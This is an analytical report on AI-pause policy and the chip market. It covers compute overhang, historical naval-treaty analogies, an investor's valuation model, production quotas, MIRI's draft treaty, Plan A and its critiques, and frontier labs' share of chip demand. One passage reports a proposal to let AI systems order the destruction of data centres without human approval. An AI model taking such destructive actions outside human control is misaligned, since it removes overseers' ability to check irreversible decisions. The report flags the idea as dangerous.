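Heninger gives several reasons why leaps are rare. Temporary restrictions tend to last, because the coalition that won them still exists when they are due to expire, while the industry that opposed them has less money. When a ban does end, some of its rules often survive. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Strict guidelines replaced the halt a year later, and the rules are still tighter than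 they were before the halt. New technologies also depend on promises of future profit. A ban makes those promises less believable, so venture capital leaves quickly and skilled workers leave more slowly. The money might return soon after the ban ends, but the workers would take longer.

Heninger's search is a weaker test than the number of graphs suggests, because only graphs containing a pause with an external cause could have shown a leap, and he does not report how many did. If only five did, one partial match would be a fairly high rate. AI may also be a special case. A reader on the AI Impacts blog argued that most other technologies were limited by research into the technology itself, so a pause left them nothing to catch up with. For AI the main limit may be compute, which this reader expects to keep getting cheaper with or without a pause. Heninger considers an overhang plausible,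 but thinks it more likely that AI would progress at a similar or slower rate after a ban, if the ban ended at all.

### Navies between the wars

A reader of Heninger's study proposed the navies of the 1920s and 1930s as a counterexample. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which largely stopped them from building new battleships. It expired at the end of 1936. Aircraft had improved greatly by then, and the United States went on to build a fleet that relied on them. By one count, its navy grew from 2.0 million tons in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945.

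Heninger found apparent overhang for the US navy and possibly the Italian one, but for no other great power. After talking to a naval-history blogger, he concluded that the figures were unreliable, because they mix warships with auxiliary vessels and seem to be wrong by a factor of ten at some points. The war is also a better explanation than the treaty, since the United States would have built many ships to fight Japan anyway. For AI, the closest parallel is a pause that ends in a military emergency, when a government might pay for far more compute than commercial investors would.

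The treaty years provide more evidence about suppliers. After 1920, British shipyards received only a fraction of their earlier orders, according to *Structural Changes, from the Ministry of Munitions to the Principal Supply Officers*, a chapter in a 2018 history of the industry. By 1937, shortages of skilled workers and equipment were delaying Britain's rearmament, with severe bottlenecks in large guns and armour plate. *Warship Building on the Clyde* (Peebles, 1986), a study of the Scottish yards, attributes their severe financial difficulties mainly to the lack of naval contracts. The yards had expanded before the First World War to build warships and could not find another profitable use for the capacity. However, only one of the warship builders, Beardmore's, failed.

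Governments can also preserve unused capacity. In Hansard (1926), the record of British parliamentary debates, an MP claims that Britain had five armour-plate plants and would need only one until 1931. The navy minister replied that he had already taken steps to preserve the plants and their technical staff. In March 1927 he told Parliament that the navy paid only for the armour it ordered, at a price he called reasonable for such small quantities (Hansard, 1927).

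The treaty was only one reason for Britain's slow start. *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, a chapter in the official history of British war production, mainly blames tight budgets for the navy's limited expansion. It also reports that the government lifted the financial limits on aircraft production in the spring of 1938. Output stayed at around 200 aircraft a month for several months because firms could not train workers fast enough, although more than a million and a half people had recently been unemployed. But in March 1939 the firms delivered 712 aircraft, compared with 210 a year earlier. They had been expanding since the mid-1930s, so they were not restarting from nothing, but the increase suggests that a shortage of trained people can ease within a year if the government pays and firms share out the work.

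AI chips are easier to repurpose than armour plants were, so a pause on frontier training would probably hurt chip makers less than the loss of naval orders hurt the Clyde, unless it also reduced demand for inference.

### A model of the financial damage

In May 2026 a private investor who owns AI shares published a model of how a pause would affect the stock market. In the model, an international agency enforces the pause for two years from the start of 2028, and AI progress slows to a fifth of its normal speed. Spending on training falls by 90 percent, which makes compute cheaper. Cheaper compute encourages more inference, and this offsets part of the loss. Investors in the model expect development to resume in 2030 under regulation that halves its pace.

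| Sector | Value before the pause | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor companies | $8tn | 56.2% | 49.5% |
| Hyperscalers | $22tn | 34.1% | 23.8% |
| Frontier laboratories | $3tn | 68.9% | 63.9% |
| AI applications | $4tn | 43.6% | 34.1% |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | $35tn | 12.0% | 0.6% |
| Total | $72tn | 27.8% | 17.6% |

The sector losses add up correctly, to $20.0 trillion immediately and $12.7 trillion after a year. But the results also list an $839.5 trillion loss in AI companies' market value, although the four AI sectors are worth only $37 trillion before the pause and lose $15.8 trillion in the table. The $839.5 trillion figure is 7.5 times the model's estimate of the present value of lost AI revenue. The model presumably applies a valuation multiple to revenue already summed over 13 years, which counts the same losses repeatedly.

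Several results largely reflect the assumptions. Share prices partly recover within a year because the investor assumes that markets briefly overreact. The long-term revenue figures follow almost entirely from the assumed regulation. AI revenue falls by 2 percent in 2028, from $930 billion to $911 billion, then grows by 33 percent in 2029. From 2030 to 2040, it grows each year at 65 percent of the no-pause rate, reaching $26 trillion in 2040 instead of $201 trillion.

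Before discounting, the two years of the pause account for only $1.8 trillion of the $543 trillion in revenue lost by 2040. If growth returned to its full rate in 2030, revenue in 2040 would be about $100 trillion. Nearly half of the revenue lost in 2040 therefore comes from slower growth after the pause.

The investor calls some of the assumptions fairly arbitrary and shows how the immediate falls change with them:

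| Assumption | Values tested | Fall in S&P 500 | Fall in hyperscalers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How central AI is to economic growth | 0.4 to 0.95 | 22.5–31.8% | 26.8–40.4% |
| Share of AI's near-term value that needs new frontier training | 0.25 to 0.8 | 22.2–31.2% | 26.3–38.9% |
| Pace of AI progress after the pause, relative to no regulation | 75% to 30% | 24.5–30.3% | 29.5–37.7% |
| Yearly growth in compute if demand were unlimited | 40% to 80% | 24.1–30.8% | 29.0–38.4% |
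| Length of the pause | 1 to 4 years | 27.5–29.6% | 33.7–36.7% |
| How many easy gains from AI remain | low to high | 27.1–28.4% | 33.2–34.9% |

When the first two assumptions change together, the fall in the S&P 500 ranges from 18.9 to 35.9 percent. The length of the pause hardly affects that fall, but it greatly affects the stock of compute. None of the tests varies the 90 percent cut in training spending or the extra inference that cheaper compute brings, which are the two assumptions that matter most for chip orders.

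### From share prices to chip output

A 56 percent fall in semiconductor shares does not mean that factories make 56 percent fewer chips. A share price reflects profits far into the future. For a company whose profits grow steadily, a standard formula is

value = next year's profit ÷ (r − g)

where r is the return that investors require and g is the growth rate of profits. Take a chip maker that expects a profit of $10 billion next year. If investors require 12 percent and expect growth of 8 percent, the company is worth $250 billion. If a pause lowers expected growth to 4 percent, it is worth $125 billion. Its value has halved, although it may sell exactly as many chips next year as it had planned.

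The investor's model does not forecast chip output, and its revenue figures are consistent with very different forecasts. If spending on chips rises and falls in proportion to AI revenue, the world's compute would grow to about 3.6 times its initial size over the two years, given the price-performance trend and the age of the chip stock assumed earlier. If owners instead buy only enough chips for the stock to keep pace with revenue, they would order fewer chips than they retired in 2028, and possibly none, because revenue falls slightly that year. By the end of 2029 the stock would be only about 30 percent larger than before the pause. If prices for AI services fell along with the cost of compute, customers would use more compute for the same money, and the result would be closer to the first case.

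Lower share prices could still reduce chip output by making it harder to raise money. Hyperscalers and frontier laboratories rely on outside funding, which some chip makers help provide. If chip makers lost half their market value, they might have to cut that support just as their customers lost other investors.

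## The view that chip production must be limited directly

Under the first two views, buyers and investors would determine chip supply during a pause. People who hold a third view want governments to control it by capping the number of AI chips that factories make, putting existing chips under supervision, or closing the factories.

Supporters of limiting chip production mainly worry that a country could abandon a pause and immediately start a large training run on chips that had been serving customers. If governments had retired the chips and the industry that makes them, that country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make this point in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), although the treaty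 they draft does not go that far. MIRI wants to halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades.

Chips are also easier to control than software, because so few companies can make them. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an online essay, made an early version of this argument when it claimed that governments could delay computer emulations of the human brain by regulating chip factories worldwide, because such factories are expensive and vulnerable to state action.

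### Yearly quotas and government reserves

The simplest limit is a quota on the number of AI chips that factories may make each year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes production quotas in its design for a "Compute Pause Button", a global system that would stop large training runs by restricting access to chips.

A quota would have to be very tight to stop compute from accumulating. In the earlier estimates, 60 percent of the world's AI compute is less than a year old when the pause begins. If a quota froze production at the level of the year before the pause, the stock would still grow to 2.2 times its starting size in two years and 3.6 times in five. With flat spending and no quota, it would grow to 3.8 times in two years and 15 times in five. Holding the stock constant for five years would require cutting production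 by about 87 percent. Factories could then replace only the chips that wear out. Because most of the stock is so new, these make up only about 8 percent of the original stock per year.

Regulators would also have to set the quota in units of computing power. If owners replace 10 of 100 chips with new ones that are twice as fast, they still have 100 chips but 10 percent more compute.

Scarcity would raise prices, which would hurt universities and small companies most. Chip makers might not lose at first. If a quota cut output by 20 percent and buyers paid 30 percent more per chip, revenue would rise by 4 percent. But Nvidia can already charge high prices, so a deeper cut would probably reduce its profits and turn it against the policy. Either way, companies would have little reason to build factories for chips they could not legally make. Production would then stay low for years after the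 quota ended, which would limit any leap in AI development but also delay every other use of the chips.

A government reserve would avoid some of this damage. The government would buy most or all of the leading AI chips at market prices and release them gradually, perhaps after a safety review every six months. Chip makers would still have customers, so they would keep investing in factories. The reserve could rent out its chips for graphics or low-risk AI work to recover some of the cost.

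Buying half of the data-centre chips and equipment that Nvidia sells in six months for a reserve would cost about $108 billion at the latest rate of sales. If price-performance keeps improving by 49 percent a year, those chips would lose nearly $20 billion in value over the following six months. A reserve would also preserve the overhang, since the government could release the stored chips all at once under political pressure.

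### MIRI's draft treaty

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would start with the United States and China and then add as many countries as possible. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared facility. Companies could keep their chips and keep running existing models under inspection. If inspectors could not tell what certain chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

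Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's governing council could also limit total annual production to enough to replace ageing chips and allow modest expansion. The draft sets no number, but by the calculation above, a limit close to the replacement level would cut production by well over 80 percent.

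The rules are stricter for chip-making equipment than for chips. Countries in the treaty could normally buy chips from each other, but the whole council, initially the United States and China, would have to approve each equipment sale. A chip is useful for only a few years, whereas a country that built factories and then left the treaty could make chips for many years. If monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible, the fallback would be to ban all new AI chips. Scher and colleagues prefer to let production continue because the chips have valuable uses.

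### Dismantling the supply chain

In 2026 one AI safety advocate proposed that governments get rid of advanced chips and close the factories that make them. Governments could compensate the companies and pay people to hand in unrecorded chips, perhaps well above their value. They might also have to watch people who had worked in the industry, in case anyone tried to rebuild it in secret. If investors expected generous compensation, the threat of closure might not slow their spending much beforehand.

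The advocate argues that consumers would lose little except AI, because phones and laptops have barely improved recently. A reader asked how much of the industry would close. TSMC makes processors for phones as well as for AI, so closing the whole company would cost far more than closing its AI production lines.

Dismantling chip production would do more than any other proposal to prevent a leap in AI after a pause, because developers would have to wait for new factories, machines and trained teams. But it would also make hidden chips more valuable. A secret project with 100,000 chips, which would matter little alongside many legal data centres, might lead the world if everyone else had destroyed their chips.

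### Plan A and its rival

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a different course, called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They hold back algorithmic progress but let compute grow. Companies must publish their research, so they gain little from racing to make secret discoveries.

Both governments still control where the chips go. Factories sell only to licensed customers, and the group expects to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to the companion essay *Introducing Plan A*. *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* explains that governments auction permits for new compute and robots and pay citizens a dividend from the proceeds. Consumer computers could become a loophole if production roughly doubled. Governments might then limit sales through tradable permits or require chips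 that cannot train AI, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the research group Forethought, calculates that the stock of compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes a takeoff about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed, a takeoff that would once have taken a year might therefore take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Under Gan's square-root rule, it would take about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040, which is still very little time to respond.

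A contributor to Plan A estimated about a 50 percent chance that the deal would dissolve or badly degrade before 2040.

Plan A's main safeguard is mutually assured compute destruction. American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each country could destroy the other's. Each country's chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other country.

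Forethought doubts that either country would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation, but under Plan A the same fear could protect a country that broke the agreement. If the United States cheated, China might not attack the American data centres because it would lose its own in retaliation. China's compute relative to the United States would also fall. In 2040 it would have a little over half as much as the United States, but only a tenth as much if both sides were left with just the chips they keep in protected storage.

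The destruction would also have to include chip factories and robots, since the cheating country could otherwise rebuild quickly. By then, this would mean destroying most of the physical economy. Forethought notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls, and expects far stronger resistance to destruction on this scale. It suggests getting around this resistance by letting highly reliable AI systems order the attack without human approval, which would clearly be dangerous too.

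Forethought leans towards starting with a ban on new compute and new chip factories while algorithms improve slowly. Governments could allow more chips later if this went badly, but they would find it very hard to destroy data centres that people had come to depend on.

The case for Plan A's order is that bigger models may be safer than cleverer algorithms. Developers with plenty of compute can use large models that reason in readable text, but a shortage may lead them to use more efficient models whose reasoning humans cannot read. Better algorithms are also easier to steal than data centres. Forethought is not sure which approach is safer.

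In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant proposed a similar variant, "Plan A*". Governments would heavily restrict the supply of compute and expect algorithms to improve more slowly as a result. The participant thought that this alone would often gain 15 to 30 years. Another participant estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If so, limiting chips would slow both the growth of compute and algorithmic progress. If much of the progress comes from small experiments, Plan A* would gain less time. Both figures are personal judgements.

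| Proposal | New chips | Existing chips | Fabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly quota | Capped | No change | Little reason to expand |
| Government reserve | Bought and released gradually | No change | Still have reason to expand |
| Scher and colleagues | Tracked; cap possible; ban as fallback | Monitored in declared facilities | Monitored; equipment sales need consent |
| Dismantling | None | Removed | Closed |
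| Plan A | Licensed; growth limited by permits | Traced and monitored | Kept within the rival's reach |
| Plan A* | Heavily restricted | Not specified | Not specified |
| Forethought's alternative | Banned at first | Kept | No new ones |

### Would the existing chips be enough?

A limit on production does not affect chips that companies already own. By the earlier estimate, even if companies stopped buying chips entirely, 60 percent of the original compute would still be in use after five years. One forum participant expected existing chips to be enough for superhuman AI, and guessed that stopping production worldwide would make the remaining time only 1.3 to 3 times as long.

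Better algorithms would make the old chips more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that their treaty leaves unmonitored, would take about two years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations. After four years of progress at that rate, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in nine days.

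For this reason the treaty restricts AI research as well as chips. The restrictions might cover thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills, and inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. A production limit without such rules would delay AI development but could not support a pause of decades. Some participants in the AI Futures Project's discussion also wanted to stop researchers from sharing discoveries. The group replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, but it was open to stricter rules if they gained political support.

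### Limits in one country

If only one country limited production, its rivals could keep building. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, half the AI Futures Project's figure. A limit on chips alone might preserve the American lead for longer. In mid-2025 the United States had about five times as much AI compute as China. If American compute stayed constant and China's grew 2.5-fold a year, China would need about 21 months to catch up. It might need less time if the American limit prompted it to invest more.

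Computing can also move abroad. *Chip production policy won’t matter as much as you’d think* argues that a data centre's location matters little except for high-frequency trading, so operators will build wherever the combined cost of chips and power is lowest. Even chips that are only a quarter as efficient can compete for inference if electricity costs less than a quarter as much. An American quota could therefore push inference towards countries with cheap power and older chips.

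Scher and colleagues propose a coalition that would refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to countries outside it. Members could own and make chips under supervision, which would give other countries a reason to join. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, could accept inspections without signing the agreement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. The plan depends on the United States and China reaching an agreement, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist.

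### The computing that people would lose

Every limit on supply also takes chips from medicine, science and ordinary business. Scher and colleagues try to reduce this loss by allowing existing models to run and by making exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. They expect little harm to other electronics, because inspectors can recognize AI chips by features such as their large, fast memory. That reasoning applies when factories stay open under supervision, but not when whole factories that also supply phones are closed. The allowances for existing models and other uses would also help less if production were capped near the level needed to replace old chips, because demand for existing models is still growing and customers would soon compete for a nearly fixed supply.

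### State pauses on data centres

Two American states tested supply limits on a small scale in 2026, when New York paused data-centre construction and Texas paused grid approvals. Both measures affect sites and power connections rather than chips. A company that cannot build in one state can wait, build in another or rent capacity elsewhere, and Nvidia can ship the same chips to another site. Total chip orders might therefore not change even if a pause stopped every project in the state.

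Developers could avoid a national limit on data centres only by building abroad, and they could not avoid a global limit on chip production by moving anywhere. State pauses would work more like a national limit if many states adopted them at once, or if power was too scarce elsewhere for projects to move. Delays would then leave buyers with chips they could not plug in, and they would probably order fewer.

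## How much chip demand depends on frontier training

The effect of a pause on chip orders depends first on what share of chips companies buy for the work it would stop. If frontier training took nearly all chips, a pause would leave factories without customers, but if it took a twentieth, chip makers might hardly notice. The best estimates lie between these extremes and differ about tenfold depending on what counts as training.

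### Who uses the chips

Hyperscalers buy most AI chips, but they rent many of them out. Epoch AI calculates that the five largest hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little. Ownership is therefore a poor measure of how much demand comes from frontier developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five largest frontier developers use, in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak computing power.

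| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The OpenAI figure is among the most reliable. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into chips using Nvidia's sales mix and the power each chip needs in a server. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a second method, which divides OpenAI's reported cloud spending by rental prices and gives 1.64 million chips. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied mainly on a leaked OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. The figures for Google and Meta are rougher because neither company discloses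 how it splits its chips between its frontier laboratory and other work, such as choosing which advertisements to show.

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip makers had sold about 20 million by then. About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. The five developers therefore used 38 to 51 percent of the compute in operation. Smaller language-model companies, recommender systems, and AI for video, biology and robotics probably used much of the rest.

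These are shares of the existing stock. Frontier developers' share of new chips is higher, because their compute is growing faster than the world's. OpenAI and Anthropic used about 18 percent of operating compute at the end of 2025 but took about 22 percent of the compute that owners added that year. Epoch AI's evidence suggests that both companies' compute will grow roughly fourfold in 2026. They would then take 27 percent of the year's additions if the world's stock triples again, and 37 percent if it grows 2.5-fold. If the other three laboratories keep their share of about 20 percent, the five together would account for roughly half of new chips.

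If frontier AI companies keep increasing their share of the world's compute, a later pause would affect a larger part of the chip market. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies start with a fifth of the world's compute and grow 33 percent faster than the total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five.

Some chip makers depend heavily on a single developer. Epoch AI considers it plausible that Amazon's Trainium2 chips made up half of Anthropic's computing capacity at the end of 2025. If so, Anthropic was using about 58 percent of all the Trainium2 capacity Amazon had deployed. A pause could hurt Amazon's chip business badly even if the industry as a whole lost few orders.

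### How developers divide their compute

Only part of a developer's research compute goes to the final training runs for the models it releases. The rest goes to running small-scale experiments, generating training data, and training models that are never released.

| Developer and period | Research and training | Serving customers | Final runs as a share of research and training |
|---|---|---|---|
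| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 26% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | not estimated |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% | not estimated |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 66% | at most 27% | not estimated |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | 79% | 21% | 22.6% (October 2024 to September 2025) |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 95% | 5% | 12.3% (July 2024 to June 2025) |

These shares measure spending. For OpenAI in 2024, Epoch AI put inference at $1.8 billion, based on press reports, and estimated research and training at about $5 billion. For Anthropic in 2025, it used a reported $4.1 billion for training and calculated $2.7 billion for inference from the company's revenue and profit margin. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, come from the documents they published when they went public.

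Anthropic's 2026 figures come from its stock-market filing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) starts with total compute spending of $8.95 billion, then subtracts $2.38 billion for paying customers and an estimated maximum of $640 million for free users. The remaining $5.93 billion covers training, research and the company's internal use of its models.

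The last column is the work of Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. For the two Chinese companies, they estimated the cost of each released model as

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed of a chip × fraction of that speed achieved) × price of chip time

The achieved speed and the rental price are each uncertain by a factor of two or more. One video model, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million, accounts for about 40 percent of MiniMax's total. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 percent. By any of these estimates, final runs are still a small part of the three companies' compute. They took about 7 percent of OpenAI's total compute spending in 2024 and, if the split between research and customers held over the full year, about 12 percent of Z.ai's and 18 percent of MiniMax's.

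A ban on large final runs would therefore directly affect perhaps a tenth of a developer's chips, while a ban on all capability research would affect half or more. The narrower ban might still free more than a tenth, because many experiments prepare for a large run and would be pointless if the run were illegal.

The categories are also becoming less distinct. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. This use counts as research spending, but the chips are running finished models. It could continue under a halt to training, but not under a rule that reserved all compute for outside customers, like the AI Futures Project's first proposal.

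### Calculating the lost share of orders

The lost share of orders can be written as

L = f × r × h × (1 − u)

where

- f is frontier developers' share of chip purchases, including chips that cloud companies buy for them
- r is the part of those chips that does restricted work
- h is the fraction of the restricted work that actually stops
- u is the fraction of the freed chips that others put to additional use.

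"Freed" here includes chips that developers were about to order. The result is a share of the orders companies would otherwise have placed. Existing contracts would delay the fall in orders.

| Input | Low loss | Middle | High loss | Lost share if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier share of purchases (f) | 30% | 50% | 60% | 4.5–8.9% |
| Part used for restricted work (r) | 10% | 55% | 70% | 1.4–9.5% |
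| Fraction halted (h) | 50% | 90% | 100% | 4.1–8.3% |
| Fraction reused (u) | 90% | 70% | 20% | 2.5–19.8% |
| **Lost share of orders (L)** | **0.15%** | **7.4%** | **34%** | |

The estimates above support the values for f and r. The low value for r applies to a ban on final runs alone, and the other two apply to a ban on capability research in general. The middle value for h is the 90 percent cut in training spending that the private investor's stock-market model assumes. No one has measured u, so its values are judgements.

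Reuse has the largest effect on the estimate, since lowering it from 90 to 20 percent multiplies the loss by eight. The definition of restricted work can change the loss by a factor of seven, but its middle value is already close to the top of the range, so the definition mainly determines how small the loss could be. Better data on who uses the chips would improve the estimate much less, because varying f across its whole range only doubles the loss.

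Chip spending would keep growing even with the high values if other buyers carried on as planned. If spending would otherwise grow by 68 percent a year, as estimated earlier, it would still rise by 56 percent in the first year of a pause with the middle values and by 12 percent with the high ones. It would be flat only if the pause removed about 40 percent of orders. For spending to fall, a pause would probably also have to reduce demand from buyers who never train a frontier model.

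### What happens to freed chips

Reusing chips freed from frontier training reduces new orders if they do work that someone would otherwise have bought new chips for. Suppose a cloud company moves 1,000 chips from a laboratory's training cluster to business customers. If the company would otherwise have ordered 1,000 new chips for those customers, chipmakers lose that order, even though all the old chips are still in use. If the customers were waiting because the company could not buy more chips, chipmakers lose no sales.

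How often each happens depends on prices. Freed chips make inference cheaper, which attracts more use, but lower prices also make new chips less profitable to build and own. For small changes, standard supply-and-demand analysis gives

u = ε ÷ (ε + η)

Here ε is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 percent, and η is the percentage by which chip output falls for the same price cut. Suppose ε is 1.5. If factories are full and chip makers earn high margins, output barely reacts to price, so η might be 0.2, and other users take up 88 percent of the freed chips. With an η of 0.6, they take up 71 percent. Over several years, companies can cancel new factories, so η might reach 6, and other users would take up only 20 percent. The three values of u in the table can therefore describe the same pause at different times, because it might cost chip makers almost nothing at first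 and a great deal later.

The evidence for a high ε is indirect. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the market as a classic case of the Jevons paradox, in which people spend more in total on a resource as it becomes cheaper to use. If cheaper compute had caused all the growth in use, ε would have to be above 1. But models also improved greatly over the same period, which attracted some of the customers, and during a pause customers would get lower prices without better models.

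Moving chips from research to customers should be technically easy. Anthropic tells investors that it runs compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", Tom's Hardware reports. Finding enough customers could be harder. Anthropic used about a third of its compute to serve paying and free users in the first half of 2026, so devoting all of it to them would have roughly tripled the supply. Its annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter, from $9 billion to $30 billion, but Epoch AI considers that pace almost certainly unsustainable.

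The adjustment looks smaller for the world as a whole. With the middle values for r and h, and the five developers using 38 percent of operating compute, a pause would free about 19 percent of existing chips. All other uses would then have 23 percent more compute. If demand from those uses kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would absorb the extra compute in less than three months. This would interrupt orders once, in addition to the continuing loss that the formula measures.

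### The chip shortage of 2026

High reuse is most plausible when buyers are already waiting for chips. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, a May 2026 paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, traces the current backlog to decisions that chip makers took several years ago. During the shortages that followed the pandemic, customers ordered more chips than they needed, to make sure they got enough. Manufacturers expanded, found that much of the demand was not real, and lost money. TSMC and the main memory makers then invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as spending on AI rose sharply.

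Chipmakers cannot add capacity quickly, because a new fab takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. The TSMC production lines that make Nvidia's and Google's newest chips have run near or above full capacity since late 2025, partly because the company has put off maintenance. TSMC reportedly refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. The H100, one of Nvidia's older AI chips, costs more to rent now than it did several years ago, although old chips normally become cheaper. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reports that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

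The middle values give a rough estimate of how large the queue would have to be. Before any reuse, frontier developers would withdraw about a quarter of all orders, including about a quarter of the unmet demand. Factories could still sell everything at current prices if, before the pause, buyers wanted at least 133 chips for every 100 that factories could make.

Google's case happens to match this ratio. Analysts cut their forecast of its 2026 chip production from four million to three million, reportedly because packaging capacity was limited. TSMC's chief executive described a much larger shortfall in November 2025, saying that demand for advanced capacity was about three times what the company could produce. Both figures are weak evidence of how large the queue would be during a pause, because Google wanted some of those chips for its own frontier models and customers may again be ordering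 more than they need.

When regulatory uncertainty held up sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in March 2026, Nvidia moved the chip's TSMC capacity to its next generation, Vera Rubin, for which it had confirmed orders. CNAS uses the episode to argue that chips for China come at the expense of American buyers. The episode also suggests that chip makers can replace lost orders quickly during a shortage. However, the waiting customers included OpenAI and Google, and a pause would reduce demand from companies like these.

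CNAS expects chip supply to stay tight until at least the end of 2026. In April TSMC's chief executive said supply would not meet demand until 2027, although customers have booked TSMC's most advanced process through 2028. The head of the memory maker SK Hynix thinks the memory shortage could last until 2030. These companies profit from the belief that chips are scarce, but they would also lose money if they overestimated demand and built too much.

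If a pause began in early 2027 and inference demand held up, unmet demand would probably absorb most of the withdrawn orders for about a year. After that it would absorb less. Chip makers increased their investment in 2026, and many of the resulting fabs should open between 2028 and 2030. If the pause lasted several years, this new capacity would arrive while some of its intended customers were barred from using it.

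Chip factories would have some other customers. Analysts cited by CNAS expect expensive memory to shrink the personal computer market by 11 percent and the smartphone market by 13 percent in 2026. If AI companies bought less memory, manufacturers could sell more to these industries, and TSMC could use some of its processor capacity to supply them too. The factories might then stay busy even if they made fewer AI chips.

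### Whether inference demand depends on better models

All these calculations assume that customers' demand will continue without better models. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace of AI development, and the asset manager Invesco considered how a slowdown might affect investment. It identified improving models and growing adoption as two sources of growth in compute demand that reinforce each other. A slowdown would threaten the improvement in models, but Invesco expected adoption to continue because today's models are already useful and should become cheaper. Developers can train small models on the output of large ones, a process called distillation, to offer similar abilities at lower cost.

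Invesco sells investments, so it has a reason to reassure people. It was also considering a mild slowdown that it expected to be short, perhaps only weeks. Its argument is weaker for a pause of several years, because businesses would eventually find most of the profitable uses for existing models.

Anthropic's accounts are consistent with growth from both wider adoption and better models. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. The number of organizations spending at least $100,000 a year with it rose from fewer than 1,000 to nearly 12,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Most of those customers are new, which points to adoption. But Epoch AI reports that demand grew especially fast for coding and for agents that carry out long tasks, where models had improved a great deal. During a pause, Anthropic might keep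 its existing customers but not see another such jump in demand.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, summarizes the company as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI does much of the work of building better AI. That warning is about losing sales to competitors, and if a pause stopped every company at once, customers would have no better model to switch to. Total demand could still fall short of expectations if people were waiting for abilities that no company was allowed to develop.

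Greater efficiency could also reduce the number of chips that customers need. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost per task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5, through both lower prices and better efficiency. If engineers cut the computing needed per task by 40 percent during a pause, customers would have to run two thirds more tasks to keep the same chips busy.

A modest change in these customers' plans would outweigh the direct effect of the pause. In the middle case, about 75 percent of orders are unrelated to the work that stops. If these customers ordered 10 percent less than planned, chip makers would lose as much again as they lose from frontier training. For total chip spending to stop growing, these customers would have to order about 44 percent less than planned, which is slightly less than they bought the year before. A smaller cut would probably be enough, because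 chips freed from training would also be harder to reuse in that case.

### Buyers outside the pause

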